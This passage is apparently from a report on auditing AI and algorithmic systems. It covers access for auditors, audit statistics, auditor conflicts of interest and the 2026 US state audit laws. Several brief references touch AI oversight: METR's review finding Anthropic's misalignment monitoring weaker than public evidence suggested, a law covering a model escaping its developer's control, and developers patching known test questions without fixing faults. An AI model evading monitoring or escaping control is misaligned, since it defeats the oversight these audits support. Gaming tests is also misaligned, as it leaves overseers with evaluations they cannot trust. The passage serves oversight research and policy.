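Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are not rigorous enough. These audits miss rare failures, and the auditor can't test the parts of a system separately. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request only because a filter intercepts it, and a black-box auditor would not know that the model behind the filter would have complied. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

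Cen and Alur argue that black-box access should be the minimum for every audit. Training data and design documents are compatible with many possible models, so only tests of the trained model provide firm evidence about how it behaves. Black-box tests also expose few secrets, and auditors can reuse them when the developer changes the model's design. But they can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and Cen and Alur accept that auditors will often need more access.

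The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ mainly in the kind of audit they address. A regulator that has to check thousands of hiring tools needs a cheap test that works on all of them. Someone who worries that a single powerful model could help a criminal build a weapon has more reason to pay for a thorough search. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from attacks on language and image models, so it is little help in judging whether an auditor of a hiring tool would learn more from the parameters than from good records of which applicants advanced.

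Some practitioners are also unconvinced. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by the commercial auditor mathbabe, treats Casper and colleagues' paper as an example of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities.

### Why companies refuse

Companies give three main reasons for restricting access. The first is protecting trade secrets. Cen and Alur think the training procedure may be the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. The second is privacy, because training data and applicants' records contain personal information. The third is security, because anyone who obtained a model's parameters could copy it or look for weaknesses to exploit. Even black-box access carries some risk, because an auditor could in theory reconstruct the model with enough queries.

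Some laws support these objections. Under California's privacy law, the rules on risk assessments do not require a business to reveal trade secrets, and EU data protection law requires measures to be necessary and proportionate. Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also object because a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

Companies could reduce the risk of leaks without refusing access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the company. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into facilities. Confidentiality agreements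 would bind auditors as they bind staff. Casper and colleagues think staff may be the greater risk because rival companies try to recruit them.

Nobody has yet designed a remote system that is both flexible enough for every test and certain to prevent reconstruction of the model. But these safeguards still weaken the case for refusing all access. A company that cites security should be able to explain why a supervised test on its own servers would be unsafe.

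### ShotSpotter: code without data

A company can also offer auditors access that doesn't suit their question. ShotSpotter places microphones in city neighbourhoods and alerts the police when its software detects what sounds like gunfire. Critics worry that it mistakes fireworks or backfiring cars for shots and needlessly sends armed officers into minority neighbourhoods. According to Geiger and colleagues, the company publicly claimed 97% accuracy, but its contract with one city guaranteed only 80%.

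ShotSpotter offered the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) a confidential review of its source code, but no data. The ACLU declined because it lacked the resources and because code alone would not settle the matter. Reading the code might have helped show whether the system stored people's conversations, which was the fear the company wanted to address, but not how often alerts were false. To measure that, an auditor needs a set of alerts and reliable evidence of what caused each one.

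Black-box testing of ShotSpotter was also impractical, since the auditor would have had to fire a gun in the street, or play a recording of a gunshot, and wait for the police to respond. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, instead used police records to examine 21 months of responses to ShotSpotter alerts. It found that 86% ended with no reported crime.

According to a report that ShotSpotter commissioned, the records were incomplete because a gun crime could have taken place even if officers did not file a report. That is a fair point. Someone may fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, so 86% is not the system's error rate. But the records do show how often an alert leads officers to a crime they can document, which matters to residents. The company's data might have helped to separate false alarms from shots that left no trace, but its contracts treated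 it as a trade secret.

### How many people an auditor needs

Even the right kind of access may not provide enough evidence. A company may cap the number of queries, and an employer may have few applicants. To compare two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 combines two common choices, a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (80% power).

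Suppose a screener advances 50% of men and 40% of women. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group, and slightly more exact versions give about 390. If the screener instead advances 5% of men and 4% of women, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 6,700 people per group because a gap of one percentage point is much harder to distinguish from chance than a gap of ten.

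This is a serious problem for audits of selective employers. The jobs in the pymetrics records averaged 2,404 applications each from all groups combined. If such a job advanced only one applicant in 20, an auditor could easily miss an impact ratio of 0.8.

Auditors can sometimes detect a difference with fewer people if they see scores instead of decisions. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and 4% of women advance compared with 5% of men only because the women's curve sits slightly lower. The auditor could then detect the difference by comparing average scores for about 1,400 people per group, rather than the 6,700 needed with decisions alone. But if the screener marked down only the strongest women, the average scores might barely differ, even though far fewer women advanced.

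### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Auditors can also save queries by not fixing the number in advance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a test that works through one person at a time:

1. A regulator sets a tolerance, such as a gap of five percentage points between two groups' approval rates.
2. The auditor takes a random record from a test pool, submits it to the model and notes the decision.
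3. The auditor finds the approval rates that best explain all the decisions so far, once assuming that the gap is within the tolerance and once assuming that it is larger.
4. If the decisions are at least 16 times more probable with a larger gap, the auditor reports a violation. If they are at least 4.75 times more probable with a gap within the tolerance, the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor takes another record.
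5. If the auditor reaches 4,000 records or runs out of them without a result, the audit is inconclusive.

Suppose a model has approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Of the true approval rates within the tolerance, 52.5% for men and 47.5% for women fit these decisions best. The decisions are about ten times more probable if the true rates are 60% and 40%, but that isn't strong enough evidence to report a violation, so the auditor has to continue. If the model keeps approving men and women at the same rates, the auditor can report a violation after about 122 people of each sex.

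Pitsiorlas and colleagues audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In data from California, one model had a gap of 9.2 points between men and women. An auditor who saw only the model's decisions needed an average of 2,349 records over 20 runs, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. An auditor who saw its logits, the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities, needed an average of 708. With another dataset and a gap of 17.2 points, the averages were 191 and 77.

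The method struggled when the gap was near the threshold. The researchers also compared approval rates only among people who really did earn more than $50,000. By this measure, two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, both over the five-point limit, but 80% and 70% of the audits that used decisions alone were inconclusive. Logits did not solve the problem, since for two other models that met the limit, tests with logits were often inconclusive, while tests with decisions were usually correct. Comparing average logits measures the gap in decisions only indirectly, and the result can be harder to interpret.

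A conventional test on all 3,362 available records identified both violations every time. That comparison favors the conventional test, because the researchers had calculated the correct answer from the same records. The sequential test's stopping limits also do not guarantee a particular error rate.

The consequences of an inconclusive audit depend on who has the burden of proof. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, another version of Cen and Alur's paper, compares two legal presumptions. If the law presumes that a system complies, the company has no reason to give the auditor more evidence, because it benefits from any doubt. If the company has to prove compliance, it has a reason to open its records. A regulator that expects results near the threshold should therefore settle who has the burden of proof before the audit begins.

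### Choosing cases along the way

Many auditors also choose their next test based on the last result. If a medical AI makes a mistake about housing, the auditor may ask more questions about housing. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. An auditor who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually report a fault, even if the system has none.

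Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a system is supposed to be right at least 80% of the time for every sizeable group of cases, and the auditor suspects that it does worse on some of them. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that accuracy is only 60%:

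- After each wrong answer, the stake is multiplied by 0.4 ÷ 0.2, so it doubles.
- After each right answer, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75.

If the system is right 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whichever cases the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence of a fault. If the system is right on only half the chosen cases, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 15 of them.

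Zhou and colleagues tested more flexible versions of this method, including on software that extracts details such as housing and drug use from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that had no information about the categories learned to focus on those where the software did worst. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the fault lay needed only 15 to 25 cases.

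A pass means less than a failure. It shows that this auditor found no fault, and in the simulations, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had one. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass can establish that a system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any fault that exists, and only as the number of tests grows very large. The method also can't supply the correct answers, so someone still has to read the clinical notes.

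### Could a fairer model exist?

Under the three-step test for unintentional discrimination, a plaintiff may have to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative. The obvious way to show this is to build the alternative, but few plaintiffs can afford to train a large model, and the employer or its vendor may refuse to share the training data.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to estimate whether such a model exists without building it. Imagine a graph of every model the employer could have trained, with the gap in selection rates along the bottom and the amount of error up the side. The lowest error possible at each gap forms a curve, called the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model is on the curve, the employer could narrow the gap only by accepting more error. If it is well above the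 curve, a fairer model with no more error should be possible. The plaintiff estimates the curve as follows:

1. The employer provides test data and a small sample of its training data, and states roughly how large its model is and how much data it used for training.
2. The plaintiff trains several small models on the sample, each with a different penalty for unequal selection rates, and records their errors and gaps.
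3. The plaintiff fits a formula to the best results. One part of the formula describes how error changes with the gap, and another describes how error falls as models and datasets grow.
4. The plaintiff enters the size of the employer's model and dataset, and compares the predicted curve with the employer's actual results.

For example, the employer's model might have a gap of ten percentage points, while the curve predicts that a model of the same size could have the same error with a gap of six. The plaintiff could then argue that four points of the gap were unnecessary.

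The formula has seven unknown constants, so in principle seven small models are enough. Cen and colleagues used far more in their experiments, trying 100 penalties three times each. Their predictions fitted the results well for models of different sizes, but the data were synthetic, and the researchers did not vary the amount of training data.

Cen and colleagues argue that the method favours the defendant, because a plaintiff's small models will rarely be the best possible and the true curve is probably lower. That is reasonable for the models the plaintiff has trained, but less certain for a prediction about a much larger model. The researchers found that several versions of the formula could fit the same results, so experts for the two sides might draw different curves. They also don't know whether a court would accept the estimate as proof. It may be more useful earlier in the case, to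 persuade a judge that the plaintiff should see more of the employer's evidence.

### Checking that it is the same system

All these methods depend on the auditor testing the system that people face. Cen and Alur say that black-box test results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the company has given the auditor the deployed version, with the same settings, filters and cut-off. A company could provide the wrong version by mistake or deliberately provide a better one.

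An auditor can check whether the tested model is the one customers use by sending the same inputs through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the outputs. With more access, the auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model file with that of the file on the live servers, and look at logs to see when the live model changed. The auditor can also send some queries without warning, so that the company can't prepare for them.

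### Evidence that only the reviewer sees

A company may show a reviewer evidence that it withholds from the public. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the internal version of the report.

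In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone who read only the public version might have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the company's safeguards too much.

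METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, so they depended on what the company had chosen to put in it. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review or removed parts of it. It did neither, but METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments.

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading AI system that had gone beyond black-box testing. METR has since had much closer access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies were taking part by February 2026. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

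A reviewer with better access may still be unable to share the evidence with the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

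That may be a good reason, but readers can't check it. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also drew on private data. It agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers can see this disagreement, though not all the reasons for it.

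### Legal routes to access

METR needed Anthropic's agreement. An auditor who can't get a company's agreement has to find a legal route, and the options depend on who uses the system. ProPublica and the MacArthur Justice Center could request public records because courts and police forces are public bodies. Private employers generally don't have to release records on request. Someone who sues an employer can ask the court to order disclosure, but judges may accept that the material is a trade secret, and Cen and colleagues note that getting it from a vendor outside the lawsuit is even harder. Regulators can often demand evidence, though they have to choose which companies to investigate.

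A law can also require an audit without ensuring that the auditor has enough information. New York City's rules for hiring tools leave the form of access largely to the auditor and forbid auditors from guessing an applicant's race or sex when that data is missing.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission audits. Article 40 also lets independent researchers request data. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. For non-public data, they must apply to a national regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and they must publish the results free of charge.

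The platform then has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. This is an improvement on ShotSpotter's position because the company can't rule on its own objection.

Researchers have been able to request non-public data since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. They could already request public data, but platforms have not always cooperated. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the process too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers only the largest platforms and search engines,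 so it doesn't help anyone who wants to examine an employer's hiring software or a court's risk scores.

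## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still have reasons not to report everything it finds. A company that commissions an audit of its own product usually picks the auditor, and the auditor knows that the company might not hire it again after a harsh report.

### How the conflict of interest works

Suppose the vendor of a CV screener wants an audit to show to customers. The vendor can influence the outcome at five points:

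1. It chooses the auditor. Before signing anything, it can ask several firms how they would run the tests and hire the one with the gentlest approach.
2. It negotiates the scope, and can leave out the product it is most worried about.
3. It pays. The auditor would like the same contract next year, and perhaps some consulting work too.
4. It supplies the evidence, so it decides which records and staff the auditor sees.
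5. It receives the report, and can publish it, summarise it in a press release or keep it private.

A vendor that hires several auditors and publishes only a favourable report can mislead customers even if nobody lies. Suppose an honest auditor has a one-in-five chance of passing a doubtful screener, because the sample is small and the standard leaves room for judgement. If the vendor hires three such auditors and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes the screener is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

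Raji, Xu and colleagues warn in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and doesn't have to do much about the findings. They also point to HireVue, which made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read its audit.

Evidence also comes from older kinds of audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen sold the energy company Enron both audits and consulting, and many people think the firm's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the $1.5 billion overstatement of Enron's profits. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails their car. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they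 had inspected before.

The evidence is mixed. One study found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets. Research on requiring companies to change auditors regularly also has mixed results, because a new auditor has fewer loyalties but knows less about the company. Many of these studies compare auditors who may differ in other ways, so an experiment that randomly assigns auditors' incentives is more convincing.

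### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports such an experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

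The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the others, they changed the auditors' terms for two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again.
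- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under the old and new terms at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only where the new terms applied. They evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly, so better training alone would not have solved the problem.

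The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the normal variation between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate reports.

The experiment tested the new terms together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. A government that adopted only the cheapest part might get much less of the benefit.

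### Would it work for software?

The Gujarat auditors used instruments to check a quantity against a legal limit. Some algorithm audits are similar. If a law requires an employer to report an impact ratio, a second auditor can recalculate it from the same records, and a large disagreement means someone made a mistake or misreported the result.

However, recalculating a ratio will not reveal that the employer left out half of the rejected applicants. The engineers in Gujarat took new samples from the chimneys instead of checking the auditors' arithmetic. A comparable check of hiring software would take fresh records from the live system. Software is easier to re-check than chimney emissions in one respect, because a second auditor can give a saved model the same inputs.

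Audit reports are harder to check for duties that have no agreed test, such as reducing a platform's systemic risks or keeping an advanced AI model under control. Two honest auditors may reach different conclusions about whether a company has met such a duty, so a disagreement would not be evidence of a false report. Paying auditors more when they agree with the checker could even teach them to predict the checker's opinion.

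Inspectors in an established field can disagree too. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions differed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Regulators could likewise have two teams of algorithm auditors assess the same system separately, measure how often they agree, and refine the standard where they don't.

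Market size also affects how well random re-checks deter false reports. If a regulator re-checks one report in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one checked, compared with 36% for an auditor who falsifies two. Hiring software has enough customers for occasional checks to deter false reports. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a regulator there would probably have to re-check most audits.

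Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would remove their reason to please the company, even where the standard is vague and there is no measuring instrument to rely on. Auditors would still have to decide what the standard meant. The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could punish them, and there is little reason to expect a company that can ignore its audit to respond as they did.

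### What reformers proposed

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. They also want an oversight board for algorithm auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of public companies. The new board could make companies change auditors regularly, ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline auditors who break the rules.

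They also propose a national database of complaints to help regulators decide which systems to examine, so that companies would not be the only ones to start audits. Every audit report would go into a register, at least in summary, which would make it harder for a company to withhold unfavourable audits and publish only a favourable one.

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini reached similar conclusions after contacting 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits. They received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommend compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a formal system to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors. They also want companies to tell people when an algorithm is judging them, and audits to involve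 the people most likely to be harmed and draw on reports of real incidents. Raji worked on both papers, so their similar conclusions are weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached them.

### The state laws of 2026

Four years later, three US states passed laws on who may audit AI systems. Illinois requires certain audits, California regulates the auditors, and Virginia ordered a study. The laws in Illinois and California take different approaches:

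| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Register due by 1 January 2029, when registration becomes compulsory | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs an audit | Large developers of advanced AI models, every year | Nobody, unless another law requires one | Nobody |
| Independence | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result | Auditors may not have interests likely to impair their judgement or audit their own work | The auditor must be free of the assessed company's control, and the fee may not depend on the result |
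| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models | The team must have the necessary skills between them | Enough expert staff, under criteria the state has yet to write |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No right of access, but the report must describe gaps in the evidence | No right of access |
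| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The report goes to the audited company | An annual report on the auditor's methods and funding, not on audit results |

### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

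The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It covers catastrophic risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Each company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. The auditor checks whether the company complies with these duties, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

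The Act deals well with some of the conflicts described above. The developer must publish a copy of the audit report, even if it is unfavourable. It must also give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. The report must name the people who conducted the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods. If the developer removes anything from the published version, it normally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

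But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it directly and may hire the same one every year. The Act bans a "financial interest" without defining the phrase, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting services to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron. The Act also lets the state Attorney General see the report only "with redactions", which could leave officials relying on the developer's judgement about what to hide.

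The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against. Under the Act, it must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the thresholds itself. Even an entirely independent auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had followed weak rules. The auditor is also expected to recommend improvements under the Act, but only to the developer's procedures for complying with the law.

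The penalties may not worry the largest companies much. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company that the audit requirement covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity from the published report may be the stronger incentive.

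### California: a register and a designation

AB 1405 requires California to set up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The full text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

The definition is narrower than some descriptions suggest. A journalist who sends invented CVs to a hiring tool probably doesn't need to register, because this doesn't involve assessing the vendor's internal controls. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, which testified on the California bills, describes the law more broadly in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, writing that it bans any unregistered person from conducting an AI audit. A registration requirement that broad could have discouraged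 the outsiders who have exposed many of the known failures.

To register, auditors give the state their contact details, any certifications they hold, and a description of their services and the procedures they follow. They do not have to pass an exam. The register must state prominently that a listing is not an endorsement. It may be most useful for dealing with bad auditors, since anyone can report misconduct and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from some of the requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

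The law as passed has weaker rules on moving between auditing and industry than an earlier draft. The draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It still bars anyone who was responsible for a system at the company from helping to audit that system for the next 12 months.

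SB 813 covers a more select group of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an organisation that falls short. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version describes a new standards commission, but the final Act gives the work to an existing agency.

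Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives companies a limited legal incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A company could reasonably pay for an audit in the hope that it would help defend a later lawsuit, which gives the company another reason to want a favourable report.

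### Virginia: a study

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let organisations apply to a state technology agency for a licence to verify AI systems, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), a page from a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The version that passed instead required a legislative commission to study the idea. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) lists the bill's effective date as 1 July 2026.

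The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what standards are available and what a framework would cost, and to report by 1 November 2026. The act sets no rules on auditors' independence, competence, access or publication. The commission was to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework. This order is sensible because a state can't easily test whether auditors are competent before deciding what they should be able to measure.

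These laws adopt several of the reformers' ideas, including compulsory audits, some publication and some supervision of auditors. None of them adopts random assignment or central payment, the two changes that most directly ended auditors' dependence on their clients in Gujarat. The rule against linking the fee to the result is useful but much weaker, because an auditor paid in full for a critical report can still lose next year's contract.

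### Does the profession exist?

The most practical objection to the Illinois law is that there may be nobody to do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) presents to accountants a newspaper column's argument that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but accountants developed theirs for financial statements, and nobody has equivalent standards for checking whether an AI developer can control its models.

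The objection that AI auditing is immature predates the law. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues for their 2022 paper that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". In April 2025 a California Assembly committee noted the concern of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, that auditing was still developing and that audits were costly. By August, the group opposed the bill outright in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Its members might have to pay for such audits, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the concern about immature methods is reasonable.

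Supporters of the laws can answer that demand must come first, because few people will train for a profession without clients. Demand seems to be growing. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates. Illinois needs only a small number of auditors, and METR's recent work with leading AI companies suggests that some people already have the technical skills.

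In a small market, however, an auditor with only two clients for this kind of work could lose half its income if one left, which would give it more reason to be lenient than a large accounting firm with thousands of clients. The states' timetables are also unhelpful, because the first Illinois audits are due from January 2028, but California has until then to set its designation criteria and another year to set up its register.

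*Going pro?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) examines professional status in the emerging field of AI assurance. States have at least three tools for building a profession: a register, which records who the auditors are; accreditation, in which a body checks their competence; and licensing, which makes it illegal to practise without the state's permission. California bans unregistered auditors from practising, but its register involves very little checking of competence.

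Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to licensing. Several studies they cite found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality, and strict licences can restrict the supply of auditors when governments need more of them. Accreditation can still have consequences, as the US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw it from an auditor who certifies a food supplier later linked to a disease outbreak. Raji and colleagues would also open accreditation to public interest groups, law firms and journalists, who may ask questions that academics and consultants overlook.

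Better qualifications would not remove the conflict of interest. A company can limit what an auditor asks and publishes, the kind of control Bogen emphasises, just as easily when the auditor is accredited. The auditors in Gujarat had a conflict of interest even though they were already able to measure pollution.

### Insiders, hired auditors and outsiders

Independence also has a drawback, because an auditor whom the company trusts can often see more and act earlier. Amazon made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, as Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount. Outsiders would have struggled to test a tool that was still in development. Hired auditors can have similar advantages, as the Northeastern team did when pymetrics let them read its code.

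Insiders depend on their employer to act on what they find. Raji and colleagues mention Google researchers whom the company dismissed and stopped from publishing criticism of large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Companies rarely publish internal audits, so there is no reliable way to tell how often managers follow the advice or whether the Amazon case is typical.

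Outsiders can publish without permission but may face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying its advertising, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

An independent auditor with access may still fail to ask the right question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a public body, regularly tests companies' facial recognition software, but for years it did not measure whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Then *Gender Shades*, an outside audit by Buolamwini and Gebru in 2018, drew attention to the problem. When NIST checked in 2019, it found that some software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

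This case suggests that a government should rely on more than one kind of auditor, even if its rules are well designed. NIST had the access to measure the problem precisely, but outsiders had to show that it was worth measuring. Internal reviewers are best placed to stop a faulty system before release. For a formal audit after release, the evidence from Gujarat favours an auditor whom the company neither chooses nor pays.

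Outsiders remain important after a company promises to fix a fault. Facebook said it would stop discrimination in its job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits found that the discrimination continued. A company has little reason to commission such follow-up audits, and a hired auditor who proposed one would be asking the client to pay for evidence that it had broken its promise.

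## New York City's hiring audits: a scope written into law

A company with little reason to commission an audit may still do so if the law requires one. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The city supplies a formula and lists the groups to compare and the figures to publish, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act leaves auditors to devise tests for broad duties.

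### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The text in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) leaves out ordinary office tools such as spam filters and spreadsheets. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase. An employer's use of the software counts if the employer does any of the following:

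- It relies on the software's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that rests on other grounds, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and references 30% each. The score outweighs each of the others, so the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it no longer needs an audit, although a low score hurts an applicant nearly as much as before. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and the city keeps no register of their decisions.

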